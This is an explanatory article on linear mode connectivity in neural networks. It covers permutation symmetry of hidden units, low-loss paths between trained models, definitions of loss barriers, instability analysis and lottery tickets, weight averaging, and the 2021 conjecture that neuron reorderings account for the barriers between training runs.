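# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry in neural networks

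## Loss landscapes, random seeds and interchangeable neurons

Two trained neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity when every network on the straight line between them performs about as well as they do. The line runs through the space of the networks' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks from independent training runs usually are not connected in this way, but many pairs become connected after the internal units of one network are reordered, which does not change what that network computes. Much of the interest in the subject comes from a 2021 hypothesis that nearly all training runs end in a single region of parameter space if the order of the units is ignored. Linear mode connectivity also makes it possible to merge two models by averaging their parameters.

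### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own set of numbers, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function (the activation) to the total. A common activation is relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Many image networks use channels in place of single neurons, and each channel is a filter that slides over the image. The multipliers and biases together are the network's weights. A network with a million weights corresponds to one point in a million-dimensional space.

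The loss measures how badly a given setting of the weights performs. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as an average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the correct answer, and ℓ for a penalty on the difference between the output and the correct answer. Plotting the loss as a height above each point in weight space gives a surface called the loss landscape, and training is a search for low ground on it.

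The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to every weight, moves all the weights a short step downhill, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The main sources of randomness are the initial weights and the order of the batches. Random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, often add more. The initial weights must be random because neurons in the same layer that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and remain duplicates. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices, so "a different seed" means the same training procedure with new initial weights and a new batch order.

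### Convex and non-convex functions

A function g is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

g((1 − λ)u + λv) ≤ (1 − λ)g(u) + λg(v).

A function is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight chord that joins them. A bowl, for example, is convex. A surface in a million dimensions is convex exactly when every one-dimensional slice through it is convex. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) rely on this fact in *Git Re-Basin* when they study a loss landscape along straight lines.

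Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. Suppose descent has stopped at a local minimum u, but a lower point v exists. The chord from u to v slopes downwards, and the function lies on or below it. There are therefore lower points right next to u, which contradicts u being a local minimum.

This guarantee does not hold for non-convex functions. The curve (x² − 1)² has two valleys, with floors at x = −1 and x = 1, and a hump of height 1 between them. Adding 0.3x raises the floor of the right-hand valley to about 0.29 and lowers that of the left-hand valley to about −0.31. Descent in small steps from x = 2 stops near x = 0.96, in the higher valley, and the slope there does not indicate that a lower one exists.

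The loss of a network with hidden layers is in general non-convex, so training could end in a poor local minimum, and the quality of the result could depend on the starting point. Researchers worried about this for a long time. Goodfellow and Saxe (2015), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, recall that fear of local minima motivated elaborate remedies such as unsupervised pretraining, but that modern networks reach negligible training error with SGD alone. The high number of dimensions may be part of the reason. Early analyses based on the physics of disordered magnets suggested that poor local minima become exponentially rare in large networks, where most points of zero slope are saddles from which the loss decreases in some direction. Huang and Deng caution that the assumptions behind this argument remain unverified for practical architectures.

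### Different weights, similar accuracy

Training runs that differ only in the seed end at very different weights but nearly the same accuracy. The rarity of bad minima would explain why these runs do well, but hardly why they do equally well. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different random starts and found their weight vectors "essentially orthogonal", with a cosine similarity close to zero (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles). In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one network design 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on the test pictures averaged 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by only 1.4 points.

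The networks differ in quality by even less than that small spread suggests. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Most of the variation was luck with the particular test pictures. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on new pictures of the same kind was about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set. The networks still compute different functions, since they make about the same number of mistakes but on different pictures. For example, 36.2 percent of the runs labeled one test picture correctly.

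Language models show much the same pattern, with more exceptions. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent within each size, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers agreed only moderately across seeds, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds at three billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order appears to produce nearly as much variation as changing both. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of 300-million-weight models had a standard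 deviation of 0.0082 across runs when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. These figures are rough, since each setting had five runs.

Networks trained from different seeds reach similar loss and similar average accuracy on data like their training data, but they can behave quite differently on other data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on some benchmarks varies greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data is fixed, while the models' ability to predict ordinary text stays relatively stable. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a band of 5 percent. Yang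 and Park then trained each model further on a new task, finding the angle between two lines drawn from city to city, and tested it on combinations of cities from different parts of the world that this further training had left out. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

### Permutation symmetry

Some of the distance between the weights of two runs has a simple source, which is that the order of the neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary. Take a network with one hidden layer,

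f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, b₁ holds the biases, σ is the activation, and each column of W₂ holds the outgoing weights of one hidden neuron. Let P be a permutation matrix, a square matrix with a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by P puts the list in a new order, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old one, so PᵀP is the identity. Now change the weights as follows:

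W₁ becomes PW₁, b₁ becomes Pb₁, W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ.

The hidden layer now outputs σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = σ(P(W₁x + b₁)). Because σ applies the same function to each entry separately, reordering the entries before or after applying σ gives the same result, so the output equals Pσ(W₁x + b₁). The next layer multiplies this by W₂Pᵀ and adds b₂. Since PᵀP is the identity, the result is W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the original output. The equality is exact and holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

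With several hidden layers, each can have a permutation of its own. The weights of layer k then change by

Wₖ becomes Pₖ Wₖ Pₖ₋₁ᵀ, and bₖ becomes Pₖ bₖ.

The left matrix reorders the layer's own neurons, and the right matrix compensates for the reordering of the previous layer. The permutation must be the identity at the input and output, since pixels and class labels have fixed meanings.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990, in work that *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) calls pioneering. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), he used it to narrow the search for good weights by constructing a cone-shaped region of weight space that contains a reordered copy of every possible network, so that a search could ignore everything outside the cone. In *On the geometry of feedforward neural network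 weight spaces*, Chen and Hecht-Nielsen (1991) pointed out that if the loss landscape has one global minimum, it has many copies of that minimum. These copies are separate points, since a discrete symmetry such as permutation replicates minima without joining them (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025).

A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (d! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d). The layers can be reordered independently, so the total number of copies is the product of the factorials of the widths (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). For three hidden layers of 512 neurons, this is (512!)³, or about 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹. Ainsworth and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 10³⁴⁹⁸, alongside an upper estimate of 10⁸² for the atoms in the observable universe. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, they give 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. All these copies are distinct points as long as no two neurons in a layer have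 the same weights.

Only the seed determines which copy a run ends at. Two runs with different seeds that learned exactly the same function would therefore almost certainly have their neurons in different orders, and their weights would look unrelated. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured this effect in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The base and instruction-tuned versions have nearly the same weights, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000 in the part of one block that Wang examined. Randomly reordering the block's 8,960 hidden neurons in the base version reduced the similarity to 0.002 but left the block's output unchanged to within rounding error.

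So the near-orthogonal weights that Fort and colleagues observed are weak evidence that two networks differ in any way that matters. Random vectors with so many entries are almost orthogonal anyway, but this isn't evidence that the networks are the same, and Jordan's runs did disagree about individual images. Whether reordering neurons accounts for most of the difference between real training runs is an empirical question. Ainsworth and colleagues offered it as a possible explanation of why such runs perform similarly.

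### Averaging two copies of the same network

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what the symmetry does to straight lines. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

For positive x the first term gives x and the second gives 0; for negative x the first gives 0 and the second contributes −(−x) = x. The network therefore computes f(x) = x for every input, and if the task is to reproduce the input, it is perfect. The first neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, the second has −1 and −1, and there are no biases. With the incoming weights written first, the weight vector is

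A = (1, −1, 1, −1).

Swapping the two neurons gives

B = (−1, 1, −1, 1),

which computes the same function. A point on the line between them is (1 − a)A + aB, where a runs from 0 to 1. Its first entry is (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. Call this number s. The other entries are −s, s and −s, and the interpolated network computes

s·relu(sx) − s·relu(−sx) = s·(relu(sx) − relu(−sx)) = s·(sx) = s²x.

The second-to-last step uses the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z with z = sx. If the loss is squared error and the inputs are scaled so that x² averages 1, the loss at each point on the line is (1 − s²)².

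| a | s | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 1 | −1 | x | 0 |

The loss is zero at both ends of the line, but at the midpoint every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. The loss along the line is the two-valley curve (x² − 1)² from above, with s in place of x. A convex function's value at the midpoint can never exceed the average of its values at the ends, so this network's loss landscape is non-convex. Later papers measure the hump in the middle as a loss barrier.

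The cancellation to zero is specific to this example, but something similar happens in any network. Averaging a network with a copy in which two neurons have swapped places gives both neurons the same weights, halfway between the two originals, so the layer has one fewer distinct neuron. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) constructed smooth paths between such copies that also pass through a point where two neurons coincide, and found that the slope of the loss is zero there, with signs of a local plateau. In a wide layer, one swapped pair may do little harm. But a random reordering of 512 neurons leaves only one in its place on average, so almost every neuron in the midpoint network blends two unrelated ones.

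In the two-neuron case, swapping B's neurons back before averaging makes B identical to A, so the line between them shrinks to a single point with zero loss. For two networks from separate training runs, nobody knows in advance which reordering is right, or whether one exists. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁵⁰⁰ possible reorderings.

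## Curved paths, straight paths and the definition (2014–2020)

Researchers were drawing straight lines through weight space for years before anyone looked for the right reordering. Goodfellow and Saxe, working with Oriol Vinyals, did so in 2014 to find out whether training has to steer around obstacles. They took a network's random initial weights θ₀ and its trained weights θ₁ and computed the loss at a series of points

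θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α runs from 0 to 1. SGD takes a winding route from θ₀ to θ₁, so the line shows a cross-section of the landscape and not the path of training. On this cross-section the loss was nearly flat close to the initial weights and then fell smoothly to the solution. Seven quite different models gave much the same picture, with some exceptions in the details. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a wide, low barrier near its initial weights, and one generative model had a second minimum of high loss, which SGD passed at a distance.

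In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), Jonathan Frankle repeated the experiment and again found that the loss declined smoothly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But on larger modern networks, the loss stayed high along most of the line and dropped only close to the trained weights. Lines that started slightly later in training crossed a loss barrier.

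Goodfellow and Saxe also measured the loss along the straight line between two networks trained with different seeds. The loss rose to a barrier between the two solutions, which were the only minima on the line. They suggested that the solutions were equally good and differed only in the direction each run had taken from the point where all weights are zero. Networks A and B in the two-neuron example lie on opposite sides of this point.

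Two solutions can be connected by a curve of low loss even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Goodfellow and Saxe considered a model with only two weights, y = w₁w₂x, trained to output 1 when x = 1, so that the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both on this curve, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. Following the curve from the first point to the second, with w₂ rising as w₁ falls, keeps the loss at zero.

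### Curved paths between independent networks

In early 2018, two groups independently found curved low-loss paths between full-sized image networks. Researchers in this area call a trained network a "mode" and say that two networks have mode connectivity if a low-loss path of any shape joins them.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself with SGD. They fixed two trained networks w₁ and w₂ as endpoints and placed one adjustable point θ between them, which has as many weights as a whole network. One of their two path shapes is a chain of two straight segments, from w₁ to θ and from θ to w₂. The other is a Bezier curve, which the ends pin down and θ pulls to one side:

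φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The point θ starts at the midpoint of the straight line. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Pick a random t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weights φ(t), which define an ordinary network.
3. Run a batch of data through that network and find the slope of its loss with respect to its weights.
4. Multiply the slope by 2t(1 − t), the share of θ in φ(t), and move θ a short step downhill.

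Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. An epoch usually takes less than 50 percent longer than in ordinary training.

The figures below are the highest test errors, in percent, that Garipov and colleagues found along each path. VGG-16 is an older image network, and the three ResNets have connections that skip layers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Random guessing gives an error of 90 percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99 percent on CIFAR-100.

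| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

The larger networks get much worse along the straight line, in two cases to the level of guessing, but a path with a single bend usually avoids nearly all of this decline. A recurrent network that predicts the next word behaved the same way. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, was 79 at the endpoints, rose to 616 on the straight line, and did not exceed 84 on the curve. The paths are not unique. Two runs of the procedure on the same pair of VGG-16 networks put the bend at points 29.6 apart, when the endpoints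 were 50 apart.

Constant accuracy alone would prove little, because a trivial path also has it. In a relu network without batch normalization (a common step that rescales each layer's outputs), multiplying the weights of every layer by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies all the final scores by tⁿ, where n is the number of layers. As t shrinks, the highest score stays the highest, so the predicted classes do not change until t reaches zero. Any two such networks can therefore be joined through the origin by a path of constant accuracy, except at the origin. The training loss rises substantially on that path but stays low on the trained curves. The trained curves also pass through networks that behave differently from one another. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced along a chain between two ResNet-164 networks and got an error of 21.0 percent. Averaging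 only the two endpoints gave 22.0 percent, and averaging three independently trained networks gave 21.0 percent.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route for a molecule to change from one stable shape to another. They placed a string of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the string. Otherwise, the networks would have slid along the string into the two valleys and left the high-loss part uncovered. After each step they spaced the networks evenly again, and they occasionally added more where the loss rose between two neighbors. Finding one path took about as much computation as training the network once.

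They connected ten networks for each of a range of architectures. On CIFAR-10, the deep networks lost at most 0.5 percentage points of test accuracy at the worst point of the path, averaged over pairs, and on CIFAR-100 at most 2.2. The title is a little too strong for training loss. For the 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the training loss was 0.043 at the endpoints and peaked at 0.298 between them. That peak is low compared with the 4.6 of an untrained network, but it is seven times the endpoint value, and training had already brought the loss below it by epoch 71 of 136. The method gives only upper bounds, so paths with lower loss may exist.

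Curved paths can be joined end to end. If the loss never exceeds 0.1 on a path from network A to B, or 0.2 on a path from B to C, then it never exceeds 0.2 on the joined path from A to C. Draxler and colleagues could therefore bound the barrier for every pair of networks by connecting one network to all the others. They concluded that the solutions are best seen as points in one connected region of low loss rather than in separate valleys. This is a weaker claim than the hypothesis of a single basin, since a connected region can twist and branch so that most straight lines between its points leave it.

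They also explained how spare neurons can open a path, with an example that involves the permutation symmetry directly. Suppose a network has two useful hidden neurons, and the goal is to swap them gradually without raising the loss. In a minimal network this can be impossible. On the exclusive-or task, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, every path between a two-neuron solution and its swapped copy misclassifies at least one case somewhere. A third neuron whose outgoing weight is zero removes the obstacle. Call the useful neurons P and Q and the spare one R:

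1. Change R's incoming weights until they equal Q's. The output does not change, because R's outgoing weight is zero.
2. Shift the outgoing weight from Q to R. The two neurons now compute the same thing, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
3. Q is now idle. Change its incoming weights to match P's, and shift P's outgoing weight to Q.
4. P is now idle. Change its incoming weights to match R's, and shift R's outgoing weight to P.

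P and Q have swapped places, and the network has computed the same function throughout. The route consists of several straight pieces, and the direct line between its two ends can still have a high barrier. Draxler and colleagues gave such routes as a reason to expect fewer barriers in networks with spare capacity. In their experiments, wider and especially deeper networks tended to have lower barriers.

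Almost all of this evidence came from image classifiers until August 2026. That month, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reported curved low-loss paths between independently trained diffusion models, which generate images, and between independently trained contrastive models, which match images with captions.

### Defining the barrier on a straight line

Linear mode connectivity requires the path between two networks to be a straight line in weight space. For networks A and B, let L(α) be the loss of the network with weights (1 − α)A + αB, where α runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is how far L(α) rises above the loss at the endpoints, and the networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. Researchers commonly measure the barrier in one of two ways.

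Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the mean of the two endpoints:

barrier = max L(α) − ½(L(0) + L(1)).

They applied the formula to the error rate, on training or test data, in place of the loss. Entezari and colleagues, who proposed the permutation hypothesis in 2021, subtracted the chord, that is, the value that L would have at the same α if it changed at a constant rate from one end to the other:

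barrier = max [L(α) − ((1 − α)L(0) + αL(1))].

The formulas can disagree only when the endpoints have different losses. Suppose A has loss 0.2, B has loss 0.6, and the loss between them rises in a straight line, L(α) = 0.2 + 0.4α. The highest value is 0.6 and the mean of the endpoints is 0.4, so the first formula gives a barrier of 0.2. The second formula gives 0 because the loss curve coincides with its chord. The second answer seems more sensible here, since the loss rises steadily to that of the worse network without peaking in between.

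The chord formula can also give odd results. If the loss rises quickly from 0.2 to 0.55 at the midpoint and then slowly to 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.15, although no network on the line has a higher loss than B. The two barriers differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, because the chord is never further than that from their mean. The gap is tiny for two runs of the same training procedure, so the choice of formula hardly matters. It matters more for networks of different quality, such as models trained on different data.

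Linear connectivity, unlike connectivity by curved paths, is not transitive. If A connects linearly to B and B to C, the straight line from A to C may still cross a barrier. The chains of Garipov and colleagues are examples. For VGG-16, test error stays below 7.3 percent along both segments of the chain, so the bend connects linearly to each endpoint, but error reaches 90 percent on the straight line between the endpoints. Showing that many networks share one basin therefore requires checking the line between every pair, or an argument that covers all the pairs.

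### When do two copies of a network stay connected?

At the time, the known examples of low-loss paths between large networks were all curved. Frankle and colleagues cite one earlier case of linear connectivity, from 2019. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained small fully connected networks from the same initial weights on non-overlapping parts of MNIST, and the test error was constant along the straight lines between the trained networks. Frankle and colleagues asked whether starting from the same weights was also enough for linear connectivity in larger networks, and if not, how much of training two networks must share.

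They called their method instability analysis:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end with different SGD noise, meaning a different order of batches and different random changes to the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished networks, and compute the barrier.

The copies share their initial weights and the first k steps of training, so with k = 0 they share only the initial weights. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points of error. This margin allows for noise and is about as large as the increases along the curved paths of 2018. Each result averages nine comparisons, with three pairs of runs for each of three sets of initial weights.

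When the copies shared only their initial weights, the smallest network, LeNet, was the one stable network. LeNet is a fully connected network for MNIST with 266,000 weights, and its error rose by less than a percentage point between the copies. For two networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. So a different order of the same data can produce a high barrier even when the initial weights are the same. This is somewhat surprising in view of permutation symmetry, because the two copies begin with identical neurons in identical positions and nothing in the procedure shuffles them. Either the neurons in matching positions drifted into different roles during training or the barrier has some other cause, and the experiment does not show which.

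The barrier shrank as k grew, and it fell below the threshold early. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps (3 percent of training) and VGG-16 after 1,000 steps (1.5 percent). The ImageNet networks took longer, with ResNet-50 becoming stable at epoch 18 (20 percent) and Inception-v3 at epoch 28 (16 percent). These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the steps examined.

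Frankle and colleagues tested whether barriers decline with k only because later copies have less time to move apart. They trained every copy for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from before. For at least these two networks, the barrier therefore depends on how far training had gone when the copies split, not on how long they trained apart. A shared early stretch of training seems to determine which linearly connected region a run ends in, but not where in that region. Altıntaş and Kwok (2025) later used a similar design in which a small perturbation of the weights at a chosen step sets the copies apart.

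### Lottery tickets

Instability analysis was originally meant to explain mixed results about pruning. Pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, can often remove 90 percent of them without harming accuracy after some further training. Training such a sparse network from the beginning usually gives worse results. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019, holds that a randomly initialized network nevertheless contains a sparse subnetwork that could have trained to full accuracy by itself. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket because it happened to start with good initial weights.

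Researchers look for these subnetworks with iterative magnitude pruning. They train the full network, delete the smallest weights (typically a fifth of those remaining), reset the rest to their initial values, and repeat until the network is sparse enough. The method worked on small tasks, but on larger ones it found subnetworks that were no more accurate than randomly pruned ones.

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each sparse subnetwork, trained them with different SGD noise, and measured the barrier between them as before. The very sparse subnetworks that reached full accuracy were stable, and the ones that fell short were not. Earlier work had made the method succeed on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by using a smaller step size or increasing it gradually, and these changes also made the subnetworks stable.

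They then changed the pruning method to reset the surviving weights to their values at step k instead of their initial values. With this change, sparse subnetworks of all four larger networks became stable at some k and began to reach full accuracy at nearly the same k. The figures for the full and pruned networks follow.

| Network | Accuracy lost when reset to initial weights (points) | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
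|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 | start | start |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

This is a correlation, and it has limits. Randomly pruned versions of LeNet were close to stable but did not reach full accuracy, so stability is not sufficient for full accuracy. The link also weakens with milder pruning. ResNet-20 could keep its accuracy with up to a fifth of its weights deleted at random, and stability and full accuracy began at about the same training step only when between 51 and 13 percent of the weights remained. Within that range, a barrier between two copies was a good sign that the subnetwork would train poorly. The results also changed the hypothesis. In larger networks, the good subnetworks exist early in training, but this method does not find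 them among the initial weights.

### Flat regions around a trained network

Researchers only partly understand why copies that separate late remain connected. Part of the reason may be that a trained network's weights can move in many directions without changing its outputs on the data. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) gave a way to construct large regions of weights in which these outputs stay the same. The regions are convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it and meets no barrier.

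The simplest case follows from linear algebra. A layer that follows 128 neurons receives 129 numbers for each example, including the constant for the bias. If these lists of numbers span only 100 of the 129 dimensions over the whole data set, each neuron's incoming weights can move any distance in the other 29 directions without changing its weighted sum, because the inputs have no component in those directions. ReLU neurons add many more such directions, since changing a neuron's weighted sum has no effect on examples where it is negative and stays negative.

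In networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons trained on MNIST, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the first kind of direction accounted for at most 7 percent of the dimensions of the second and third layers. All the directions together accounted for 16 to 64 percent, if one layer changes at a time and each neuron stays active on the same examples. In a network of width 64, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along the flat directions as along arbitrary ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

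These regions can explain only part of linear connectivity, because all networks in such a region give nearly the same outputs on the chosen data, while linearly connected networks can disagree about individual examples. The regions also do not explain reordered copies of a network, which are separate points.

### Averaging networks with a common start

Garipov and colleagues had already found linearly connected networks whose predictions differ. To get several networks from one training run with little computation, they took a network that was about 80 percent trained and repeatedly raised and lowered the size of its training steps, saving the weights at each low point, every two to four epochs. Two of the saved ResNet-164 networks gave different predictions on 14.6 percent of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 20.0 percent for two independently trained ones. Yet the training loss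 and test error were lower along the straight lines between successive saved networks than at the ends. When this happens, averaging the weights of two networks produces a network that is better than either and takes no more computation to run.

Averaging the weights of models with a common start is now a standard technique. The 2025 NeurIPS tutorial on model merging presents it as the core method of the field and lists linear mode connectivity among its foundations. The common start is often a large pretrained model, which different people then fine-tune by training it a little further on their own tasks. Fine-tuned versions are much like copies made at a late step k, so averaging them has a good chance of working, although long or aggressive fine-tuning could still separate them. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging as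 most prominent in federated learning, where many devices train copies of one model on their own data and combine the weights. The same scheme suits clusters of machines connected by slow links, since each cluster can train its own copy for many steps before the copies are averaged. Adilova and colleagues point out that averaging done only at the end of training cannot succeed unless the loss at the midpoint is low enough.

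## The conjecture that permutations account for the barriers (2021)

*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, October 2021) proposed that the order of the neurons accounts for nearly all of the barriers between independently trained networks. It conjectured that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier lies on the straight line between any two of them. The researchers admitted that this was bold and presented their experiments as attempts to disprove it. If the conjecture is true, almost all training runs end in one basin up to reordering, and separately trained networks could be averaged in the same way as copies trained from a common starting point.

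### The formal statement

Let P(θ, π) be the network θ after the permutation π has reordered its neurons, and let B be the loss barrier, measured from the chord. The formal conjecture is that there is a width h such that, for any feedforward network at least that wide, there exist a set S of solutions and a function Q that assigns a permutation to each member of S, with two properties:

1. B(P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂) ≈ 0 for every θ₁ and θ₂ in S.
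2. A solution found by SGD belongs to S with high probability.

The conjecture covers only sufficiently wide networks. Entezari and colleagues gave no value for the minimum width h, which may be large. Ito, Yamada and colleagues note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) that earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 needed 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16.

The set S can exclude exceptions such as an occasional failed run, or solutions that exist in the landscape but that SGD hardly ever reaches. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation connects, but stressed that these do not contradict the conjecture, because SGD did not produce them. The conjecture sets no threshold for "≈ 0" or "high probability".

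The function Q is easy to misread. It depends only on θ₁, so a single reordering of θ₁ has to work for every θ₂ in S. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, pointed out that this differs from the informal statement, and that later papers often misquote it. They separated two more natural readings:

- **Weak connectivity:** for each pair of networks, some permutation of one removes the barrier to the other. A different pair may need a different permutation.
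- **Strong connectivity:** each network has one permutation, and after every network has been reordered by its own, no pair has a barrier.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, but not vice versa. The difference matters when averaging three or more networks, because each network needs a single ordering of its hidden units that works with all the others. The 2021 paper's illustration of the conjecture shows strong connectivity, but its theorem proves only weak connectivity, and only for networks with one hidden layer at random initialization.

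The formal condition is stricter than both. Networks A and B from the two-neuron example differ only in the order of their neurons. The set containing just these two has strong connectivity because swapping B's neurons makes it identical to A. But the set fails the formal condition because A's only two orderings are A itself, which has a barrier with B, and B, which has a barrier with A.

Read literally, the formal version would make reordering unnecessary. The initial weights are drawn the same way for every neuron in a layer, so SGD is equally likely to reach any ordering of a given solution. Reordering θ₁ by Q(θ₁) has the same effect on the barrier as reordering θ₂ by the inverse permutation. Since Q(θ₁) does not depend on θ₂, the reordered θ₂ is another typical result of SGD. If the barrier is nearly always close to zero after reordering, it must therefore be so without reordering too.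 Barriers measured at ordinary widths contradict this, and Entezari and colleagues clearly did not intend it. Most later work tests weak connectivity. For example, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, state the hypothesis for two solutions at a time.

### Why permutation and not rescaling

ReLU networks have another exact symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

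Rescaling can also create barriers. Rescaling both neurons of network A from the two-neuron example, (1, −1, 1, −1), by 10 gives (10, −10, 0.1, −0.1), and both networks compute f(x) = x. At their midpoint, the incoming weights are 5.5 and −5.5 and the outgoing weights are 0.55 and −0.55, so the output is 3.025x and the loss is about 4.1. Swapping the neurons of one network before averaging changes the output to −2.025x and raises the loss to about 9.2. The barrier grows without limit as the rescaling factor increases. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make barriers arbitrarily large in a broad class of networks, and extends the result to a setting that includes permutations.

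Entezari and colleagues nevertheless set rescaling aside, because the conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD finds. They cited earlier evidence that SGD favors solutions with weights of balanced size, so two runs are unlikely to differ by a rescaling factor like 10. SGD does not favor some permutations over others. Ignoring rescaling therefore depends on an empirical claim about training, and that claim could be false for training methods that leave the weights unbalanced.

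### Barriers before any reordering

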